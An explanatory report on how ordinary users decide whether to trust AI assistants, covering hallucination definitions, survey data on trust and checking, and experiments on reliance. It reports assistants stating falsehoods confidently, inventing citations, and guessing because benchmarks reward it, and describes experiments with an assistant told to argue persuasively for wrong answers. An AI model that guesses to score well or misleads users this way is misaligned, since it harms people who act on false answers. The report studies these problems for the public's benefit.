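# How everyday users decide how far to trust AI assistants, and whether vendor claims of fewer hallucinations can be checked

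## What do calibrated trust and hallucination mean?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions in ordinary language about health, money, law, news and work. Most answers to everyday questions are right, but the wrong ones often read just as smoothly. For example, someone who bought headphones online, opened the box and disliked the sound might ask an assistant whether the shop must take them back. The assistant replies that the law allows fourteen days for a return, opened or not. The buyer can accept this and send the headphones back, check it against the shop's terms or a government page, or disregard it and ask somebody else. Checking takes a few minutes. A wrong answer may cost the buyer the price of the headphones, and a wrong answer about the dose of a child's medicine could do far more harm. Companies announce that each new model makes fewer things up, which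 should affect the buyer's choice if the claim is true and someone can check it.

### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary for this choice predates chatbots and comes from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controls. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting or underusing it). They traced much disuse to false alarms. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

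Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. With an assistant, trust is a person's expectation that the answer is right, and reliance is accepting the answer or acting on it. The two often differ, so surveys of trust are a poor guide to what people do. A buyer with no time to check may act on an answer they doubt, and another may believe the answer but still ring the shop to confirm it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments that measured behaviour and argue that trust scores do not show whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

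There are four possible outcomes each time:

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts it | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| User rejects it | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A user who accepts every answer accepts 10 wrong ones. Another user picks 30 answers at random and checks them against a definitive source. On average, this user catches 3 errors, one for every ten checks, and still accepts 7 wrong answers among the 70 left unchecked.

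Errors are seldom spread evenly, though. Suppose 50 of the questions concern well-documented matters, on which the assistant is always right, and 50 concern local rules, on which it is wrong 10 times. Thirty checks confined to the local rules catch 6 errors on average, twice as many as 30 checks spread at random over all the questions. A fourth user checks nothing and rejects ten answers on hunches that are no better than chance.

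| User | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks 30 at random | 90 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Checks 30 of the local rules | 90 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Rejects 10 on a hunch | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Suppose a user relies on hunches and accepts 90 of 100 answers from an assistant that got 90 of them right. The user's acceptance rate matches the assistant's accuracy, but the user accepts nine of the ten wrong answers and rejects nine correct ones. That is 18 mistakes, while accepting every answer would produce only 10.

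Calibrated trust therefore has to mean trust that rises and falls with the assistant's accuracy on the kind of question asked, not just trust that matches its average accuracy. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the system's capability, and add two properties. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes a more capable system from a less capable one. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or only to the system as a whole. Someone who expects 90% accuracy on every question in the example has the right overall level of trust but no resolution. They trust the assistant too little on the documented matters, where it never fails, and too much on the local rules, where it fails one time in five.

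People's real decisions about whether to trust advice can resemble hunches. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from the model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants followed it in about 69.5% of cases, which is close to that rate, but they accepted about 61% of the wrong advice and rejected about 28% of the right advice. Their final judgements were correct only 64% of the time, whereas accepting all the advice would have made them correct 75% of the time. All of them had some experience with used cars and could study the photographs and specifications, so they could compare the advice with their own opinions. People asking about refund law often have no opinion of their own, and would probably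 reject less of the advice, whether right or wrong.

Whether underreliance or overreliance is more common depends on the setting and on how researchers count them. In the question-answering games of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct AI advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The second figure leaves out people who ask the AI because they do not know the answer, so overreliance may look rarer than it is. Other studies add the two errors together, take their ratio or report them separately, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), so a single "reliance score" from one experiment is rarely comparable with a score from another.

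### What counts as a hallucination

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. The term covers two different failures, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination.

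A factuality hallucination is a false statement about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a claim that hunters wiped out the "Parisian Tiger" in 1885, when no such animal existed. A faithfulness hallucination departs from a document or instruction that the user supplied. If an article reports that the American drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the model's summary states that the regulator rejected it, the summary is unfaithful regardless of what the regulator actually did.

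An answer can be faithful to its source or factually correct without being both. If the headphone buyer pastes in the shop's terms, and the terms misstate the law, a faithful summary will repeat the error. A summary that silently corrects the terms is true but unfaithful. Some researchers use the word hallucination only for departures from the evidence the model was supposed to use, and treat factual error separately. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces these shifts in usage and notes that the definition determines what a test measures. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post by the company behind ChatGPT, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", which excludes unsupported statements that happen to be true.

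Hallucinations can be counted by claim or by response. The claim-level rate is the share of factual claims that are wrong, and the response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error. If ten answers make twenty claims each, and four of those 200 claims are false and fall in three of the answers, the claim-level rate is 2% and the response-level rate is 30%.

A model abstains when it says it does not know instead of answering. Abstention can change a model's hallucination rate without any change in what the model knows. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about a wide range of subjects, the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained on nearly a third of the questions and Gemma on fewer than 3%. GPT-5-Mini declined about half the questions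 in the same test, and an assistant that declines half of its users' questions is of limited use to them.

### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argues that learning to predict text produces false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly, so models rarely get them wrong, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. The OpenAI post compares the task to labelling photographs of pets with the animals' birthdays. A program may learn to tell cats from dogs, but it cannot work out a birthday from a photograph.

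The mathematical argument goes through an easier task. Take a pool of statements, half valid and half erroneous, and try to sort them. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Where the model sorts badly, it also puts too much probability on false statements, and so will sometimes produce them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

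*rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors.*

Two corrections loosen the bound. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong and one is right. The second is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, as they tend to after this stage of training. For facts with no pattern behind them, the hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

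This bound applies to a model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further to act as an assistant. It does not make hallucination inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models for the fact that assistants still guess. Of ten popular benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule), nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. When "I don't know" earns nothing, even a random guess at a birthday is a better strategy, because it has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point.

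On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. Scoring that counts only right answers ranks the older model higher, even though the newer one is plainly safer to ask. Still, more than half of the answers the newer model gave were wrong.

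*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, tests a simple remedy on the same questions. The model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%, and three other companies' models showed the same pattern. The remedy therefore lowers a model's score on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. The experiment does not show how far leaderboards influence what companies train, though OpenAI did release a model that abstains on half of SimpleQA and scores slightly lower as a result.

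### What web search and longer reasoning change

Web search helps with rare facts because the assistant can find a page and answer from it, even if the model didn't learn the fact in training. Search can't find facts nobody has published, such as some people's birthdays, and it helps only when the assistant uses it. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. None of the three searched the web, either because they lacked access or didn't use it, and each invented a different expansion. Even when an assistant does search, it may pick a bad page or attribute to a good page something that isn't there. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in long conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding, and checked whether the cited sources supported the answers. The best configuration tested,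 Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated at a rate of about 30%. The test was designed to be hard, and newer models have replaced that one, so the figure isn't an estimate for everyday questions today. It does show that a page linked beside a claim may not support it.

Longer reasoning, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers, helps most where the answer can be worked out. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Reasoning cannot supply a fact the model lacks, and the evidence on such questions is less favorable to reasoning models. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about things that do not exist. Reasoning models were more likely to abstain when asked simply whether the thing existed,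 but they failed substantially more on the other kinds of question and hallucinated more overall than models without reasoning. The cause of this gap is still unknown. The length of the reasoning alone cannot explain it, because GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

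## What do people go by when they decide whether to believe a chatbot?

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 49% of American adults use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question a little differently. Roughly a quarter of adults use a chatbot every day. Looking for information is the most common purpose (42% of all adults), and one adult in five gets medical advice from chatbots. Getting news is less common but growing. Another Pew report, Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026), found that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier.

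### What people say about trust and checking

Surveys of trust in AI answers produce figures from 17% to 58%, mostly because the questions and the people surveyed differ. For *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, asked people around the world about news from chatbots. For its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), it asked people in six countries about ChatGPT by name and about the AI-written answers that search engines place above their results. Pew also asked Americans about those search answers, and the newsletter Plainspoke reports the result in *Tuesday, December 8, 2026* (2026).

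| What people said they trust | People asked | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| News from AI chatbots | General public, 2026 | 20% | Reuters Institute |
| News from AI chatbots | Chatbot users only, 2026 | 44% | Reuters Institute |
| News from AI chatbots | Non-users only, 2026 | 17% | Reuters Institute |
| ChatGPT | General public in six countries, mid-2025 | 29% | Reuters Institute |
| AI answers in search results | People who had seen them, six countries, mid-2025 | 50% | Reuters Institute |
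| AI summaries in search results, "at least some" | US adults who had seen them, August 2026 | 58% | Pew, in Plainspoke |

The figure for ChatGPT covers everybody in the sample, including the fifth to a third of people in each country who did not recognise the name. Averages across countries also hide large differences between them. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reports that only 6% of people in Britain trust chatbots' answers. The gap between users and non-users does not show that using a chatbot makes people trust it, since people who already trust chatbots are more likely to start using them and those who have had bad answers may stop.

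Haner reports that in Pew's August survey, 57% of people who ever get news from chatbots said they at least sometimes see information there that they think is inaccurate. Pew did not check the news itself, so this figure covers only errors that people noticed or thought they noticed. Plainspoke reports that 29% of chatbot news users find it easy to tell what is true, while 36% find it difficult and 34% are unsure.

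In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. That figure is easy to misread because it includes all respondents, and only 9% of them used chatbots for news. Among those users, the figure is 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, which quotes the same research. The Reuters Institute's 2025 report found that among people who saw AI answers in search results, 33% always or often clicked the links, 37% sometimes did and 28% rarely or never did. Many respondents also said they verify answers about health or politics.

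Clicking a link is only a rough sign that someone is checking the answer. About half of the chatbot users who click through say they want more detail, though chatbot users who click through mention verifying the news more often than people who come from search engines or social media. The Reuters Institute also warns that respondents may misremember what they do, or report what they think they should do.

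### What people do when checking is easy

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded which pages people opened instead of asking them afterwards. The 199 participants, aged 19 to 78, each answered six multiple-choice questions on a survey page with a built-in chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot had already given its answer when the page opened. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, in a random arrangement they knew nothing about.

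The researchers chose questions that chatbots tend to get wrong because sources conflict or a detail is easy to miss. One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study. A 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and the chatbot wrongly answered elephants.

Each participant got either a neutral or a warm chatbot, at random. To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers. The rewritten answers began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. All the answers, neutral and warm, included working links. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button that opened Google results for the question, or go to any other website or AI tool. A browser extension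 logged the address of every page they visited. They earned £12.50 an hour plus an accuracy bonus of ten pence a question.

Most participants checked either every answer or none. Not counting chatbots and AI search summaries, 82 people opened at least one web page for each of the six questions, 63 never opened any, and 54 looked up some answers but not others. Yet when the researchers asked at the end how people had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. The 54 and the 115 are not strictly comparable, because some participants checked with another AI tool, but they suggest that people think their checking is more selective than it is.

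Participants' general trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether they looked elsewhere after getting the chatbot's answer. Among people otherwise equally inclined to check, an increase of one standard deviation in trust (roughly the difference between an average participant and one more trusting than five in six others) divided the odds of opening an ordinary web page by about 15. The more trusting participants did send the experiment's own chatbot more messages, so some of them were asking it to confirm its own answers. Whether the answer was right, how warm the chatbot was, and how familiar people felt with the topic made no detectable difference to whether they looked elsewhere.

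Yazan and colleagues conclude that whether people check an answer depends more on their prior trust than on the answer's properties. However, they measured trust after the six questions. By then, anyone who had looked things up had probably found an error or two and had good reason to report less trust. The link between distrust and checking may therefore exist partly because checking lowered people's trust. The finding about the answers does not have this problem, because the researchers assigned right and wrong answers at random.

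People probably check less in ordinary life than they did in this study. Each answer had a search button below it, participants knew that software was logging the pages they visited, and most people who began the survey left when they learned they would have to install the logging software. Even under these conditions, 28% of participants visited no other page.

The number of ordinary web pages people opened to check answers was also unrelated to their accuracy. A likely reason is that the researchers had used the most common misleading answer in the search results as each question's wrong answer, and many participants said they chose whichever answer several sources agreed on. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted more of them, so their accuracy may be due to the kind of people they are rather than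 to the extra checking.

The experiment also shows what happens when people lean on a cue that has no connection with accuracy:

| Participants who… | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong | All six questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusted chatbots more | more accurate | less accurate | no clear difference |
| felt familiar with the topic | more accurate | less accurate | no clear difference |
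| thought the question hard for a chatbot | less accurate | more accurate | slightly less accurate |
| knew more about chatbots and AI | no clear difference | more accurate | no clear difference |
| got the warm chatbot | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Trust and familiarity changed how many answers people accepted but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, so losses on the wrong answers cancelled gains on the right ones. This is partly because whether each answer was right was decided at random, so no opinion formed before reading it could predict the outcome. Outside the laboratory, people may have good grounds for their opinions about which questions chatbots tend to get wrong.

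### Confident wording and length

People who do not know a subject have little to go on except how the answer reads. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared the probability a model assigned internally to its answer with how likely readers thought the answer was to be right after reading the model's explanation. Readers overestimated the model's accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal probabilities did. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

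The model's internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about its reliability that was missing from its default wording. When the researchers changed the explanations to express doubt where the internal probability was low, readers' judgements improved. So developers can make a chatbot's wording track its accuracy, but a reader cannot tell from a confident tone whether a developer has done this.

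Several other experiments reviewed by Yazan and colleagues had similar results. Anderl and colleagues (2024) found that people considered information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia page, and were worse at detecting inaccuracies in the conversation. In a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues (2025), people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and several explained that its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". Si and colleagues (2024) had people check claims with help from either ChatGPT or Wikipedia. The ChatGPT group was faster and about as accurate overall, but did worse when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong.

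If anything, a longer answer is a reason for more caution. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with five claims then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with twenty claims has about a 33% chance. The longer answer may still be more useful, and its main point may be just as likely to be right, but a reader who accepts all of it is more likely to believe something false.

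Some people learn that fluent prose can lack substance. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025), a modern languages student said ChatGPT's writing "sounds great if you skim it" but has little content. She was judging essays and ideas in her own field, though, where she could recognise thin material.

### Warmth and human-likeness

A friendly tone has no obvious connection with accuracy, and Yazan and colleagues designed their experiment so that it had none. Even so, participants who used the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of agreeing with its wrong answers as those who used the neutral one. The researchers call the effect subconscious because only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining their decisions, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

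The evidence for this effect is weaker than it first looks. Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth made people more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers (p = 0.030), but it raised agreement with right answers by almost as much, and that result only narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). The effect also misses the threshold when all the answers are pooled. The warm chatbot did not make people significantly less accurate either, perhaps because some of those who accepted its wrong answer would otherwise have picked one of the other two wrong options. However, a colder comparison chatbot might have shown a larger effect, since participants rated the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one only 5.7.

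Studies that ask people about their trust in chatbots disagree on whether warmth and human-likeness matter. Bouyzourn and Birch surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science, and interviewed four. How expert ChatGPT seemed was the best predictor of how far the students trusted it, while how human it seemed had no significant relation to their trust. One interviewee said that any attempt to be human-like made her feel tricked. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Jung and colleagues (2024) in which perceived human-likeness did predict trust in ChatGPT. They also cite a study by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was objectively worse.

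These results could all be true. People may honestly report that friendliness does not sway them, or even puts them off, and still defer to a friendly chatbot a little more often when their sources conflict. A questionnaire would miss that. Only one experiment here recorded people's choices with the same content in both styles, and it found a small and uncertain effect.

### Links to sources

In a study by Yazan and colleagues, participants who wanted to check a chatbot's answer mostly went somewhere other than the links beside it, and many mentioned the search results. The researchers had instructed the chatbot always to provide links and discarded any answer with a dead one, yet these links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants opened. Looking elsewhere can be sensible, because a page the user finds is more independent of the chatbot's answer than one the chatbot selected.

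Both right and wrong answers carried links, so the presence of links didn't help people tell them apart. The experiment also couldn't show whether links make people more trusting, because every answer people saw had them. There are hints that they do. One participant said they trusted the warm chatbot because of its enthusiasm and the information behind its sources. In a study of Snapchat described below, users of a chatbot that gave no sources named this as a reason not to rely on it for facts.

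A link is a reason to believe a claim only if the linked page supports it, and a user can find that out only by opening the page. Tests by Fan and colleagues showed that models with web search can still attribute to a page something it does not contain. A computer science postgraduate in the Edinburgh interviews trusted ChatGPT for gathering information until he looked up the references it had given him and found that some did not exist.

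### Familiarity

Yazan and colleagues asked people how familiar they felt with each topic, and those who felt more familiar were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. Real knowledge should help, since an expert can recognise a wrong answer without looking anything up, but a little knowledge may make a wrong answer more believable. Someone who vaguely remembers reading about elephants and mirrors will find "Asian elephants" convincing. Another question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot's answer was a mosquito, which fits the common knowledge that mosquitoes are the deadliest animals.

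Participants' confidence in their own final answer was a better guide. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who felt surer of their answer were more often right. They rated their confidence after any checking, so the rating may partly reflect what they had found.

People who use a chatbot more often tend to trust it more. In the survey by Bouyzourn and Birch, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.9 for less frequent users. Frequent use may build trust, or people who trust ChatGPT may use it more, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT slightly less than those who did not, at 3.1 compared with 3.4.

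In the experiment, participants who were more familiar with AI terms did better when the chatbot was wrong and no worse when it was right. They were no more likely than others to check its answers, so they may have been better at weighing what they found. This was the only trait in the study that helped in one case without clearly hurting in the other, though its benefit across all six questions was too small to be statistically significant.

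### The type of task

A sensible user would trust an assistant more on the tasks it does well. Bouyzourn and Birch asked their students to rate their trust in ChatGPT for eleven tasks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Summarising, explaining and coding scored highest, at about 3.0 each. Gathering information scored 2.9, problem-solving 2.5, and finding sources scored lowest, at 2.2.

The low rating for sources matches a known weakness of chatbots at the time, so the students' trust followed accuracy to some extent. But the researchers did not measure ChatGPT's accuracy at any of the tasks, and some of the ratings are hard to read as judgements of accuracy. Entertainment scored 2.2, nearly as low as finding sources, and it is unclear what would count as a wrong answer there. Students may have been rating how useful ChatGPT was for each task or how well it did it.

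Some of the differences seem to depend on how easily users can spot a failure. A computer science undergraduate said he trusted ChatGPT for debugging "because either it gets it right or I still have the bug". He could accept its suggestion without much thought because running the program would show whether the bug was fixed. Summarizing a long report ranked as high as coding, but someone who has not read the report cannot see what the summary left out or got wrong. Task type is therefore a useful cue when it tells people how they would find out about an error, but the apparent simplicity of a task is a poor reason to trust the answer.

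Bouyzourn and Birch found that, of all the tasks, trust in ChatGPT for finding sources correlated most strongly with overall trust. They suggest that students may be confusing confident output with accuracy, but the data only weakly support this. The correlation was 0.31, not far above the 0.24 for problem-solving, and students gave finding sources the lowest rating of any task. Students who trust ChatGPT in general may just differ most from those who don't when they rate it on a task it is known to fail.

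### How trust shifts with the situation

A single rating cannot show how trust changes from one use to the next. *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) followed 27 people for four weeks in 2024 as they used My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, however they liked. The participants were Swedish and Norwegian adults aged 20 to 30 with little experience of My AI. They answered open-ended questions after one week, midway and at the end.

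Most of the Snapchat users found My AI good enough for recommendations, ideas and everyday advice. One followed its carbonara recipe and was pleasantly surprised. Many of the same people would not rely on it for scientific or other factual information, because it gave no sources. "I wouldn't use it for any other purpose than inspiration or ideas", one wrote. This seems to be the reverse of the Edinburgh ratings, where gathering information ranked above ideas and entertainment. People probably meant different things by trust, since a Snapchat user who tries a recipe is relying on the answer without needing to be sure of it.

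Participants' expectations also affected how much they trusted My AI. Those who treated it as a search tool compared it with other AI systems and were often disappointed, while those who saw it as a social chatbot forgave its imprecision.

Over the four weeks, some people came to trust the chatbot more, finding it more natural to talk to and discovering new uses for it. Others grew more critical as they noticed inaccuracies, a lack of transparency or advertising, and several said they would stop using it after the study. My AI was easier to try because it was in a familiar app, Snapchat, but some people suspected the company of being after their data. People can have such worries about privacy and motives and still expect the answers to be right.

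Landerberg and colleagues recruited a small sample through their own contacts. They did not test whether My AI's answers were correct, so the study cannot show whether the people who became more critical judged its reliability more accurately than those who became more comfortable. It does show that asking people whether they trust a chatbot, without naming a task, may produce an answer that doesn't apply to the next thing they ask it.

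### When accepting an unchecked answer makes sense

People can reasonably leave some answers unchecked. According to Joko and colleagues (2025), cited by Yazan and colleagues, 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. Nobody can check them all, and someone who tried would lose most of the time the chatbot saved.

Users can roughly estimate when an answer is worth checking. Suppose 5% of an assistant's cooking answers are wrong and a wrong one wastes half an hour. A user who doesn't check loses a minute and a half per answer on average, which is less time than most checks would take. If the question is about the dose of a child's medicine, a five-minute check is worthwhile even if only one answer in a thousand is wrong. These estimates only work if the user has some idea of the error rate and checking would reveal the error, and neither is certain.

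Other experiments support the view that checking less does not always do harm. Kaiser and colleagues (2025) had people use either Google or ChatGPT to choose the best of several options. The ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and chose equally well. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), searching online even made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

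Skipping checks is easiest to justify if people save their effort for the questions that matter. The Reuters Institute's respondents said they do this for health and politics. Yazan and colleagues found little sign of this, but every question in their experiment was worth the same ten pence, so participants had no reason to check one more carefully than another. On medical questions, where the stakes are higher, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that people with access to an AI checked other sources significantly less than people without it, and their answers were less accurate.

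Other people trust chatbots too little. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot often rejected right answers, and this scepticism made them slightly less accurate over all six questions. The researchers also count people who looked up every answer as underreliant. That seems harsh, because the chatbot was wrong half the time and checking a right answer before accepting it takes only a little time. Underreliance does harm when people reject right answers without checking them.

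It is harder to say whether people who avoid chatbots altogether trust them too little. In Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), six in ten non-users named lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots. Worries about privacy and accuracy were the next most common reasons. Someone with a good doctor and no interest in chatbots may lose nothing by ignoring them. For someone who cannot easily see a doctor, the alternative to an imperfect answer may be no answer. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, a survey by a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found slightly higher trust in AI health information among people without regular access to care. Their greater need may make using a chatbot more reasonable, but the answers are no more accurate, and these people are also the least able to have a professional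 check them.

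## Can people learn from their own use how reliable an assistant is?

People can rarely learn from ordinary use how far to trust an AI assistant, because they would have to notice its errors, see enough answers to judge how often it makes them, and use the same product throughout. By contrast, someone who watches the weather forecast every evening finds out the next day whether it was right, and after a few months has a fair idea of how far to trust it.

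### Learning with and without the right answers

People do learn how reliable an AI is if they find out immediately whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched short animations of coloured dots. After each one, an AI named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence as a percentage, and participants judged whether it was right. The dot counts were equal, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. In the version where the AI overstated its confidence, participants judged it correctly 55% of the time in the first ten of fifty rounds and 87% in the last ten. In another version, the AI was right more often when it reported low confidence. Participants still improved, from 42% to 69%, though 44% of them learned little or nothing.

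These conditions were unusually good for learning. Participants got feedback after every round, and the AI was wrong half the time, so fifty rounds contained about 25 errors. An assistant that gets 5% of its answers wrong would make only two or three errors in fifty answers.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without the verdicts. Undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much the students relied on it.

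In the third of the four experiments, the fifth question was one that the student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. This is how many students it won over:

| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students never saw the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

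With feedback, a bad record made students much more resistant. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. A good record can also make people trust an assistant too much. Of the students who had correctly learned that the assistant was reliable, 67% then gave up a right answer because of it.

Students could detect some falsehoods on their own. In their first conversation, on a question they felt sure about, the assistant persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. True arguments had no such advantage on questions students were unsure about. Without feedback, 89% of students accepted the assistant's answer to such a question after it had been wrong four times, and 90% did after it had been right four times.

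The experiments probably exaggerate how often an assistant talks people into errors, because the researchers told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and chose questions people tend to get wrong. The lack of feedback is more realistic. Jones and colleagues note that the results of financial or dietary advice may take a long time to appear, that a failed job application has many possible causes, and that some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer. They also found that reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. If that holds outside the laboratory, a user who never notices an error will keep trusting the assistant about as much as on the first day.

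### Errors that users do not notice

Suppose an assistant gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and the user notices 2 of the errors. The assistant will seem 98% accurate to the user, although it is 90% accurate.

Unnoticed errors can also reverse a comparison between subjects. Imagine a nurse who asks an assistant 100 questions about nursing and 100 about tax, and who recognises most errors about nursing but few about tax:

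| Subject | Wrong answers | Share the nurse notices | Errors noticed | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 5 | 80% | 4 | 96% |
| Tax | 20 | 10% | 2 | 98% |

The nurse would conclude that the assistant is slightly better at tax, even though it is wrong four times as often there. These figures are invented, but other users face the same problem. People mostly ask about things they do not know, so they notice the fewest errors on the subjects where they rely on the assistant most.

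Nobody has a good estimate of how many errors people notice in everyday use, but small studies suggest that they notice a low share outside their own field. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in 50 conversations. Most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions, but 12 responses made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as figures that were slightly off or invented book titles credited to real authors. Users did not always notice, and in two cases a user preferred the response with the most mistakes. An expert on Italian comics tested and challenged the model and caught it inventing things. Twelve responses are far too few to give an error rate, but they show what kind of error people can miss.

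Expertise helps less with errors in details that experts don't normally check. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed a model's answers to scholarly questions. Before they had a list of error types to look for, no more than three mentioned any particular type of hallucination. They caught false citation details only by chance, as when one expert saw a mistake in their own name. Once they had the list, some types of hallucination were among the errors they found most often.

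Users seem partly aware of assistants' errors. Most of the people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell whether ChatGPT was right, especially on subjects they knew. One said that wrong answers sometimes had odd wording, but this doesn't help much with errors that read smoothly. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% couldn't tell. Some of the 18% have probably seen hallucinations without recognising them.

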